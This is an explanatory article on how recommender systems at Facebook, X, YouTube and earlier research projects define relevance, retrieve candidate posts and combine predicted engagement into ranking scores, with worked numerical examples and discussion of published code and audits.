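# How recommender systems decide what is relevant and what is seen

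## What a ranked feed is and what "relevant" means in it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user. The items may be posts, videos, news articles, songs or products. Recommender systems produce the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and most internet users encounter several such systems a day.

A person who opens Facebook while waiting for a bus will look at perhaps thirty posts. Her friends, her groups and the pages she follows have posted far more than she could read since her last visit, so Facebook needs a rule for choosing which posts she sees. In August 2013, Facebook said that about 1,500 posts were typically available per visit, according to MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead*, which is based on an interview with Lars Backstrom, then Facebook's engineering manager for feed ranking. Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts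 in their feeds in 2016, according to an essay on social media algorithms from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

The simplest rule is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. It requires no prediction, but it favours accounts that post often, and newer, trivial posts soon bury important ones, such as a wedding announcement. Experiments usually compare ranked feeds with a chronological feed, and people who say that a platform "amplifies" something often mean relative to that baseline.

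A ranked feed requires data about people. An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Engagement is any recorded response to the item, such as a click, a like, a reply, a share, or the number of seconds it stays on the screen. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the software gathers the available posts, a lightweight model picks about 500 of them, and further models predict how the user will react to each. The system combines those predictions into a "relevance score" and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. In systems of this kind, the score is usually a weighted sum of the predictions.

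Meta writes there that the system predicts what a user will find "most valuable and relevant". Further down the same page, it says the predictions help select the content "you're most likely to engage with". These are different properties, and the meaning of "relevant" stretched from the first to the second over about fifty years.

### From an assessor's verdict to a reader's rating

In library science and early research on search, a relevant document was one that answered a query, and a person decided whether it did. From the 1960s, researchers tested search methods on a fixed collection of documents and a fixed list of queries. Assessors marked which documents answered each query. A good method returned most of the marked documents and few others. Assessors disagreed about borderline documents, but their judgments did not depend on what any searcher later clicked.

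The flood of email and online discussion in the early 1990s posed a different problem, because nobody had typed a query. Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992) described Tapestry, a mail system from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, in *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry*. They used "collaborative filtering" to mean that people help one another filter by recording their reactions to what they read. A Tapestry user could write a filter that fetched every message Smith had endorsed, or every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to. The second filter already relied on behaviour rather than ratings, but the user still picked the colleagues herself and presumably knew why she trusted them.

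Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, replaced that choice with a calculation. Readers of Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion boards, rated articles from 1 to 5. A server then predicted how each reader would rate articles she had not yet seen, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again. Three readers are enough to show the method, here with invented ratings:

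| | Ruth | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Article 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Article 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Article 4 | ? | 5 | 2 |

The server first works out how closely Ruth's past ratings move with each of the others', on a scale from −1 (opposite) to +1 (in step). Omar's ratings rise and fall with Ruth's, so his correlation with her is +1, although he is milder in both directions. Pia's is −0.5. All three average 3 on the first three articles. Omar rated article 4 two points above his average and Pia rated it one point below hers. The prediction for Ruth starts from her own average and adds the others' departures from theirs, each multiplied by the correlation:

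3 + (1 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) ÷ (1 + 0.5) = 4.67

Pia's low rating raises Ruth's predicted score because the two have tended to disagree. The calculation uses no information about the subject of article 4. The same reasoning applies to records of which videos each person liked, finished or skipped, with the assumption that people who behaved alike will like the same things. Current systems use much larger models, but a good deal of their power still comes from this assumption.

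The assumption can fail. Resnick and colleagues cited an earlier study of five newswire readers whose preferences barely correlated, but argued that a larger group might contain closer matches. They also argued that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so their servers kept a separate table for each discussion group. An article that nobody had rated got no prediction.

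The meaning of the GroupLens number was fairly clear. Users were to give an article "the rating you wish GroupLens had predicted", so relevance was the reader's own judgment, given deliberately after reading.

Rating takes effort and mostly benefits other people, so Resnick and colleagues expected fewer ratings than would be best for everyone. In a pilot test with four people, the discussion group on films produced so many articles that none of the participants would read even a quarter of them, and the group dropped out of the test. The reading software also timed how long each user spent on each article, but the servers collected those times without using them. Some services kept using deliberate ratings well after this. Netflix's million-dollar prize of 2006, for example, was for predicting how many stars a customer would give a film.

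### EdgeRank and the turn to prediction

Facebook's News Feed launched in September 2006 without any ratings to work from. Chris Cox, a Facebook vice president, later described the first ranking method as "turning knobs". He and a co-worker ranked photos slightly higher or other kinds of story slightly lower, often after angry emails from users.

The Next Web (2011) described EdgeRank, the formula that followed, as a combination of affinity, weight and time. An "edge" was an interaction with a post, such as a comment or a like. For each edge, the formula multiplied three numbers: how close the viewer was to the person behind the edge (affinity), how much that type of action counted (content weight), and how recent it was (time decay). The post's score was the sum over all its edges.

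With invented values, a close friend's comment from this morning might contribute 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.35, and an acquaintance's like from a minute ago 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, for a total of 1.55. Outsiders never learned the real values. In this scheme, a relevant post was a recent one that people close to the viewer had interacted with. The formula used past behaviour, but as Facebook described it, it did not make a prediction that could be checked against later clicks.

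According to Backstrom, Facebook moved to machine learning around the start of 2011. He told MarTech that the new model contained as many as 100,000 adjustable numbers, with affinity, weight and decay still among the inputs. For every post, the system now estimated how likely the user was to like it and how likely she was to hide it, and so whether showing it was "a net positive". This approach has a practical advantage over EdgeRank because the user's response to each post shown provides the correct answer within seconds, and engineers can train the model on billions of these responses.

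The list of predictions has since grown much longer. Meta now names, among others, the chance that a user will scroll past a post, open it full-screen, look up who else liked it, or follow a link and stay on the outside website. Explicit feedback still counts too. A user can press "Show more" or "Show less" to temporarily raise or lower the score of similar posts, and one of the models predicts whether she would press "Show more" if offered the choice.

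### Relevance without an independent measure

Tarleton Gillespie's *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014) gives a reason to doubt that this history is one of steady progress towards measuring actual relevance. Gillespie, a media scholar, treats "relevant" as the same sort of judgement as an editor's "newsworthy". There is no independent measure of how relevant a set of results is, so an engineer who changes the ranking can only decide that the new results seem right, or take some user behaviour as a sign of satisfaction. Either way, somebody inside the company has made a choice, and Gillespie wants scholars to study those human and institutional choices instead of treating the algorithm as an abstract technical achievement.

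Engineers regularly test their predictions. In the standard test, which Resnick and colleagues proposed in 1994, they delete some known ratings from the table and see how well the method restores them. The same test works for likes, but it measures how well a model predicts likes, and someone had to decide beforehand whether a like amounts to relevance. Surveys have the same problem because they replace one chosen measure with another, though perhaps a better one.

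Two Facebook announcements show the company deciding what counts as relevant. In *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* (2015), the company observed that one person may spend ten seconds on a post because they enjoy it and another because their connection is slow. It therefore decided to compare the time each person spent on a post with the time the same person spent on others. If they stayed significantly longer than on most posts, that was "a good sign that content was relevant". A year later, in *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (2016), the company began to predict how long a user would read an article after clicking on it. It excluded loading time and considered reading time only within a threshold, so that long articles would not gain an unfair advantage. Both corrections are sensible, but Facebook could not have derived them from the data alone.

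The same difficulty affects the evidence that ranking works. In 2013 Facebook said that when it tested showing posts in chronological order instead of ranking them, people read fewer stories and left fewer likes and comments. In *How does Facebook decide what to show you?*, Blackman (2013) quoted this passage below his complaint that he had never known about friends marrying, graduating and moving away, while people he hardly knew flooded his feed. Both accounts can be true. Facebook's test shows that ranking increases reading and reactions, which is roughly what the ranking aimed to do, but not whether people missed less of what mattered to them. Facebook nevertheless used engagement to decide which changes to keep. Backstrom said the company had tried showing one person's posts in time order, whatever their scores. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* reported that the feature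 was sent back for redesign because it led to less engagement.

### Why advertising-funded firms count time and interaction

The way companies make money explains a good part of why they chose this measure of relevance. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about 98%. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, named two main drivers of revenue: delivering engaging experiences, and making money from that engagement. Engagement raises revenue partly because a user who scrolls for longer passes more places where an ad can go. Li said the number of ads shown rose 14% because of growth in engagement and users, along with changes in how many ads the company places.

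This does not mean that advertisers buy the order of ordinary posts. In AFP's *Facebook tunes ranking of stories in news feeds* (2013), a Facebook product manager said that the company worked out the most relevant feed first and then created slots for advertising, as a newspaper might. The two processes may be becoming less separate. Li said that Meta is building models to recommend posts and ads at the same time.

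Revenue is a poor target for a ranking model. As the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains, a company may want users to be happy and to come back next month, but it has no good way to measure how much showing one post at one moment contributes to that. Companies can measure engagement immediately for every post, so they use it as a proxy for the larger goals. When YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time, it replaced one proxy with another. Meta also uses engagement as proof of relevance, which is a problem. Li told investors that reshares and time spent are "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", but if people spent longer on posts they valued less, those two indicators would still show an improvement.

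### From followed accounts to any post

EdgeRank and its first successors ranked posts that users had, in a loose sense, asked for. The Knight essay distinguishes three ways a post can travel. Under subscription, it reaches the people who follow its author. In a network, those followers can also pass it on to their own followers. Facebook and Twitter made this possible by adding share and retweet buttons, and Twitter worked almost entirely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In a purely algorithmic feed, a post goes to the users the system predicts will engage with it, regardless of whom they follow. Platforms mix all three, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic feed.

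TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, built its app around such a feed, called For You, where users spend more than 70% of their time on the app. Facebook and Instagram followed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), found that Americans spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most of what replaced that content was short video from accounts the user has neither friended nor followed, which Meta calls "unconnected" content.

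The time figures come from Meta's own exhibits, and Meta had a reason to stress them because its defence against the monopoly charge was that it competes with TikTok and YouTube and is no longer mainly a place for friends. The court put friends' original posts at under 15% of what users see in Facebook's main feed, while one exhibit gave 25%, possibly because it included posts that friends had reshared. By either count, most of the feed comes from other sources.

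Showing posts from strangers affects what relevance means, because the system can no longer rely on the user's decision to follow an account. Following is a deliberate signal of interest, though a crude one, since people follow accounts they later ignore. Without that signal, the system has to predict whether a stranger's video is relevant from what the user and people like her have done before. The number of eligible posts also grows, from the 1,500 of 2013 to nearly everything public on the platform. In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that, beyond posts from friends and strangers, the company's image and video generators would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content".

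## How millions of posts are cut down to a list of candidates

When nearly every public post is eligible for a feed, running a company's best model on every post for every user would take too much computation. Large recommender systems therefore begin with retrieval, a fast, rough selection that narrows the posts to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. Only these candidates go on to the slower model that predicts reactions.

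X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published code for this process. X released the code behind its current For You feed on January 20, 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). Substantial updates came on May 15 and on August 13, when the published code became 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

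### One request, from history to feed

According to the description that accompanied the May code (X, 2026), when a user opens the For You feed, the software first fetches her recent engagement and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers posts from two main components. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts she follows, while Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the August code also contains SimClusters, an older component that finds strangers' posts through communities of similar accounts.

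The system attaches details to each post, such as its text, its author and the length of any video. It then discards duplicates, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked, posts containing words she has muted, and old posts. Antipov gives the age limit as 48 hours, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted trace of the August code, found different limits for different sources.

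Phoenix then predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or report each remaining candidate, and the system keeps the candidates with the highest relevance scores. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material, and keeps only one branch of any conversation.

By the blogger's count, a request starts with a few thousand candidates. The system selects 50 of them and shows 35, keeping the other 15 to replace any posts that the last filter removes. After that, the default software for placing ads separates posts that are safe for brands from those that are not, and may reorder ordinary posts so that each ad appears next to suitable ones.

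### Two-tower retrieval

Phoenix finds strangers' posts with a two-tower model, which consists of two neural networks. One turns the user's features and engagement history into a vector, or list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system multiplies each number in the user's vector by the number in the same position in the post's vector, then adds up the results. The posts with the largest sums, called dot products, become candidates. Engineers usually train such networks on past engagement, adjusting them until a user's vector has large dot products with posts the user engaged with and small ones with other posts.

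The small demonstration model that X released in May uses vectors of 256 numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the first number roughly stands for football and the second for cooking. In real vectors, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning. A user who mostly reads about football and sometimes about food has the vector (0.9, 0.4). Three strangers have posted, and the last column gives the relevance score the ranking model would assign if it received the post. All values are invented.

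| Post | Vector | Dot product with the user | Relevance score if ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match report | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76 | 1.1 |
| Match-day recipe | (0.5, 0.7) | 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Road closure near the stadium | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.21 | 2.4 |

If retrieval keeps two posts, it keeps the match report and the recipe and drops the road closure. The road closure would have come first in the feed, perhaps because the user lives on that road and has replied to every earlier post about it. The ranking model could have detected this, since it processes her individual past actions together with the post. The retrieval model reduces her whole history to two numbers, which are too few to record her interest in one road. With 256 numbers it would lose less detail, but still some.

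The road closure post might still reach her another way. Thunder would fetch it if she followed the author, and a later request might retrieve it after her history has changed. But it can't appear in this feed, because every later boost and adjustment applies only to candidates. Its absence is also hard to notice, because X has no impression to learn from and no record that she would have replied.

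Companies accept such losses because the method takes little computation. A post's vector does not depend on who is looking, so the system can compute it once and use it for every user, whereas the ranking model has to make new predictions for each pair of user and post. According to Antipov, Phoenix searches millions of posts. If 6 million are eligible and 3,000 become candidates, retrieval does most of the selection, keeping one post in 2,000 before the system predicts any likes. The ranking model then chooses 50 of the 3,000, or one in 60.

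### New posts and new users

Engineers call GroupLens's trouble with unrated articles the cold-start problem, and systems that learn from engagement still have it. A new post needs impressions to collect engagement, but until it has some engagement, the system has little basis for showing it to strangers.

X's SimClusters system had sorted about 20 million accounts into some 145,000 communities. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that in an older version of X's code, from September 2025, the feed software looked up how well a post matched a viewer's communities only if the post had at least nine likes. An author with few followers may never get the nine likes that an author with many followers gets in minutes.

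X's August 2026 code contains a partial remedy. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system can raise one candidate's score to about that of the 15th or 16th post in the feed, if the candidate has had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov adds that the post must be less than a day old and that some of the settings vary between experimental groups. The boost is applied after scoring, so it helps a new post only if retrieval has already found it.

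New users pose a similar problem because they have no history to turn into a vector. The data X fetches for each request includes the topics a user follows and "starter packs", which the model could use instead. The August code also has an option, off by default, that multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.00001 for brand-new viewers. With this option on, newcomers would see almost only posts from accounts they follow until the system had learned more about them.

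### Scoring each post alone

The ranking part of Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, and X adapted its code from xAI's Grok-1. A transformer normally lets every part of its input influence how it processes every other part. X blocks the connections between candidates, so a post's score can depend on the user's history but not on the other posts being scored with it. X calls this "candidate isolation".

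This makes scores reusable. The blogger found that the system stores up to 750 positively scored candidates for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, the system can build the next feed from the stored scores without running retrieval or the ranking model again. This is one reason a refreshed feed may look so much like the last one.

A model that scores each post alone, however, cannot adjust when eight of the highest-scoring posts come from one author, or when five of them repeat the same news. X handles this with later steps that move an author's second and subsequent posts down and spread similar posts out. Engineers wrote the rules for those steps by hand.

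### How much hand-written ranking remains

That is hard to reconcile with X's statement that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A feature is information a model receives about a post, its author or the viewer. It is hand-engineered if somebody chose to calculate it because they expected it to matter. A heuristic is a fixed rule of thumb.

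Twitter also published the 2023 version of its feed, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes as a pipeline that gathered about 1,500 candidates per request, roughly half of them from followed accounts. A simple model thinned these out, and a larger one scored the rest using several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. The older code also included a hand-built reputation score for each account, based on who follows whom and scaled to between 0 and 100. In the 2026 system, the model is instead supposed to work out what matters from the record of what the user liked, replied to and shared.

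Further down the same document, X words the claim more narrowly, as "no manual feature engineering for content relevance". That may well be true of the ranking model, but it doesn't describe the whole system well. X's list for May contains ten filters before scoring, two filters after selection, and two adjustments to the finished score. Some of these filters only remove broken items or carry out the user's wishes, such as blocking an account, which shouldn't depend on a neural network's guess. But the age limit on posts and the lower scores for strangers' posts are editorial judgments about what a feed should contain.

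The August code includes more heuristics. The blogger reports that original posts from people who follow each other get extra credit for a predicted reply, and that a special filter covers Brazil's 2026 elections. The system also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. Bekavac and Mayer found the same default in the September 2025 code, so at least one heuristic stayed the same through the rewrite. Without a list of the heuristics X had, it is impossible to judge whether it removed "most" of them.

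### What an audit of the code could establish

Replacing hand-written rules with a trained model also makes published code less informative. The code Twitter released in 2023 multiplied a post's score by 4 if its author had a paid blue checkmark and the viewer followed them, and by 2 if the viewer did not. Anyone who read the code could see these boosts. They no longer run in the 2025 version, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether it raises a post's score, or by how much.

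Their paper, *A Code-Level Audit of X*, appeared in November 2026 but covers the September 2025 code. X's help pages still referred to that repository, and the audit had begun before X published the rewritten system. The older release has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish. The two researchers therefore started from the finished feed and worked backwards, following each decision to the component and the data behind it. At every step they checked that the running feed could actually reach the code in question. They then sorted the components by how much an outsider can learn about them:

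| What the release contains | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its numbers | What the component does | Dropping posts older than 48 hours |
| The rule, with numbers set elsewhere | What it does, but not how strongly | The discount on strangers' posts |
| Only a call to an outside service | That a decision takes place, and what comes back | Labels from the language model Grok |
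| Only a name | Almost nothing | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into retrieval |

As an example, they traced how a reply by an author with a paid checkmark could reach a viewer who does not follow that author. About 35 sources could supply posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and settings outside the code determined which of them ran. The 48-hour rule was fully visible in the code. An outside model then predicted 15 kinds of engagement. With the default settings, the system multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow its author, and by 0.75 again because it was a reply, leaving about 56% of the score. Up to four filters could then remove the reply if Grok had labelled it as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

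The audit found 13 dead ends, places where running code depended on something X had not released. The ranking models were missing, as were the instructions and definitions behind Grok's labels. An outsider could see that a post might be labelled "spam" or "low quality", but not the criteria for either label. X kept the real values of the score's 30 weights elsewhere, and the defaults were all zero, which would have made every post's weighted sum zero.

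One Grok label recorded a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But they found that the system could log how many posts of each leaning it showed each viewer, although this logging was off by default. They could not determine from the code whether X had switched it on, or what other software might read the logs.

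They also found 36 references to missing settings in leftover 2023 code that the current feed never reaches. They write that if they hadn't checked which code was reachable, they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer runs. This is a good reason to be cautious about the many posts in which people claim to reveal "what the algorithm wants" from a few lines of code.

### After the August release

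The August 2026 release addresses some of these complaints, at least for the newer system. According to Antipov, it contains the weights X says it uses, the rules for limiting a post's visibility, and the code X uses to train and run Phoenix. Social Media Today reported that X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair, and why they see particular content".

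X has still not released the training data. It supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations so that outsiders can run the software without X's infrastructure. They can study how the model processes an input, but what the real model favours depends on what it learned from the behaviour of real users. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), argued in January that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his political views into the algorithm, because it is enough for the model to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Researchers can't test this claim with the code alone. They would need the trained model, or experiments on what users see.

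X can also change live settings without publishing anything, and these settings can differ between groups of users in an experiment. In March 2023 Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, yet the repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited received only two substantial updates after its first release. Outsiders also need assurance that X's servers run the published code. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised in July 2026 to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the running system matches it. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but reading code in advance is a much weaker check than comparing it with a live system.

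Even with a complete and verified copy of the code, outsiders would not know its effects. In an essay on the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute warned against reading the checkmark multipliers of 2 and 4 as a doubling or quadrupling of reach. A higher score puts a post in front of more people, whose reactions then change how widely the system shows it, so reach could less than double for one post and more than quadruple for another. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and it would have had to run an experiment to find out.

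## How predicted reactions become a relevance score

The system in X's August 2026 release uses weights to combine a set of predictions about each post into a relevance score. It learns to make those predictions from records of what people did with posts they saw earlier.

### Past impressions as training examples

Each impression gives the ranking model one training example. The inputs are the data the system had when it showed the post, such as the viewer's recent history, the post and its author. The labels record what the viewer then did. If she liked the post and scrolled on, the label for "like" is 1 and the labels for "reply", "repost" and "report" are 0.

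During training, the model predicts a probability p for every label. The error of each prediction is usually measured as −ln(p) if the user took the action and −ln(1 − p) if not. Suppose five impressions have identical inputs, and one of them led to a like. If the model predicts 20% for all five, the total error is 1.61 + 4 × 0.22, or about 2.5. A prediction of 10% gives 2.7, and a prediction of 40% gives 3.0. The total is lowest when the prediction equals the true rate, so repeated small adjustments to reduce the error move the model's predictions towards the rates in the data. When a well-trained model predicts 20%, therefore, about one in five impressions of that kind led to a like.

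A label of 0 may mean that the viewer disliked the post, enjoyed it without pressing anything, or scrolled past before reading it. Rare actions, such as reports, give the model little to learn from, because even a very large data set contains few of them.

### The actions X predicts

X listed 15 predictions in the description of its May 2026 code. Eleven concern actions that X treats as good signs: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, opening the author's profile, watching the video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering on the post, and following the author. The other four concern pressing "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author, and reporting the post. By August the list had grown to about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, and some of the new predictions estimate an amount, such as how many seconds the viewer will spend on the post.

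The system multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The unwelcome actions have negative weights, so a post loses points if the viewer seems likely to mute its author.

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at X choose the weights. Li and Gao describe the first task as forecasting and the second as a judgement by the platform. More data would improve the estimate of whether a user will reply, but it can't determine how many likes a reply should be worth. A company can test different weights and keep those that raise a measure such as daily visits, but someone still has to choose the measure. Twitter took a similar approach, according to the documentation of its 2023 ranking model. It first set the weights so that each kind of engagement added about the same amount to an average score, and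 later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics.

The positive weights from 2023 come from Social Media Today, and the two negative ones come from Twitter's documentation. The August 2026 values come from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), a marketing agency's copy of the settings in X's code. A dash means the list has no such entry.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
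|---|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then responds to | 75 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | 12 | – |
| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | 11 | – |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | 10 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Quoting | – | 5 |
| Sending by direct message | – | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
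| Sharing through the phone's own menu | – | 2 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | – | 0.4 |
| Opening a link | – | 0.2 |
| Expanding a photo, opening a video, watching a video of 10 seconds or more, clicking on a quoted post | – | 0.05 each |
| Watching at least half of a video | 0.005 | – |
| Time spent on the post, per second | – | 0.004 |
| Opening the author's profile | – | 0 |
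| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 model made one prediction covering "not interested", blocking and muting, so the −74 weight applied only once. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time showing the system what they did not want.

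### The same two posts under different weights

Suppose the model predicts that a viewer has a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. For post B, both chances are 2%. All other predictions are zero.

| | Like | Reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 2% | 2% | 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.28 | 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11 |

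Post B comes first with the 2023 weights and post A with the August 2026 weights, although the posts, the viewer and the predictions are the same.

A is 18 percentage points more likely to get a like, and B is one point more likely to get a reply, so B scores higher whenever a reply counts for more than 18 times as much as a like. That ratio was 27 in 2023 and 10 in August 2026, and it has probably fallen further since. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code from early December 2026, gives the like weight as 0.708. If the reply weight is still 5, the ratio is about 7, and A scores 0.19 while B scores 0.11.

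X gives extra credit to original posts from people who follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. If the viewer and both authors follow each other, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.41 with the August weights, so B ranks first again.

### Why a large weight may have a small effect

The August weights apply to predicted reactions, not to counts of actual ones. For reports, the formula multiplies 234 by the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually tiny, rather than subtracting 234 points each time somebody reports it. Many users misread the weights as applying to counts. Copying a link was said to be worth 40 likes, and one report was said to cancel 468, because 234 ÷ 0.5 = 468.

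For post A, the predicted like adds 0.10 points. A report probability of about 1 in 2,340 cancels that. At 1 in 1,000, the report term is −0.234 and the total falls to −0.084. The August code then compresses negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so A would rank below every post with a positive total. A small predicted risk of a report can therefore lower a post's rank a great deal, even though the "468 likes" claim is wrong. Actual reports may also affect the post, for example through moderation or later training.

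According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how often people take an action and how much X values it. Few people copy links, so a prediction that someone will do so would hardly affect the score without a large weight. In Li and Gao's collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, the average tweet had 2,108 impressions, 39 likes and 3.8 replies, so about 1.9% of impressions led to a like and 0.18% to a reply. At those rates, an average post would get 0.009 points from likes and 0.024 from replies with the 2023 weights. The lower reply weight of August 2026 would reduce the points from replies to about 0.009, about the same as from likes, even though the weight on a reply is still ten times the weight on a like. This estimate is rough because the impressions include views outside the For You feed, and election posts may draw more arguments than others.

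The weights also change often. Mick reports that the "not interested" weight went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. It grew in size by exactly 10% in each of the first two steps and by 5% in the last. These round percentages suggest that someone adjusts the weight by hand, much as Chris Cox described "turning knobs" at Facebook in its early years.

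### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

X adjusted the weights of existing predictions. YouTube made a larger change in 2012, when it replaced the main behaviour it was trying to predict. Its recommendations had favoured videos that people were likely to click on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012), the company told creators that it would now favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, including on later videos.

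Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the change immediately reduced views by 20%. YouTube kept it because it regarded watch time as a better sign of value to viewers than views.

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) described how they trained a model to estimate watch time. The model learned to separate impressions that led to a click from those that did not, with each clicked impression weighted by the time the user spent watching. Its output therefore approximates the expected watch time per impression. For example, if YouTube shows each of two videos 100 times, the first might get 20 clicks because of a misleading thumbnail, but people leave after half a minute, for a total of 10 minutes. The second gets 5 clicks and people stay for four minutes,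 for a total of 20 minutes. The model should score the second video higher because it produces twice as much watch time, even though it gets a quarter as many clicks.

Watch time is also a flawed measure, since people sometimes spend an hour on videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to give videos they had watched one to five stars. Goodrow wrote that the company counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model on the answers it has to predict how everyone else would respond. YouTube thus returned to something like the deliberate ratings of GroupLens, although it predicts them for most viewers.

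Recommender systems also weigh survey answers against other signals. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a YouTube system that predicted both engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Engineers tuned the weights by hand to balance engagement and satisfaction. The system multiplied the predictions instead of adding them, so one very low prediction could pull down the whole score.

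### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing the goal of Facebook's product teams from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would favour posts that led to conversations, especially between friends and family, and warned publishers that their reach might fall. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

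To use this goal in software, Facebook assigned points to each type of interaction. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) published the values in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, which drew on documents copied by former employee Frances Haugen. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted these values according to how close the people interacting were. Before that adjustment, four significant comments counted for more than 100 likes, regardless of what the comments said.

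The documents describe complaints about the new ranking from publishers and political parties. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that the ranking rewarded divisive material over BuzzFeed's better work, citing the success of a BuzzFeed post on things white people say. Facebook's researchers also heard from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed the change in ranking. Facebook's data scientists concluded that the approach had harmed important kinds of public content, including politics and news.

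This evidence shows what publishers believed more reliably than it shows how large the effect was. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own output, and a party has reasons to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. Still, the complaints came from people who watched their results closely, and Facebook's researchers took them seriously.

Facebook answered that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. Lars Backstrom, by then a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working against this. Zuckerberg later said that the company had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. These answers are compatible with the documents, because a company can accept a fall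 in total time spent while its new weights increase the share of posts that start arguments.

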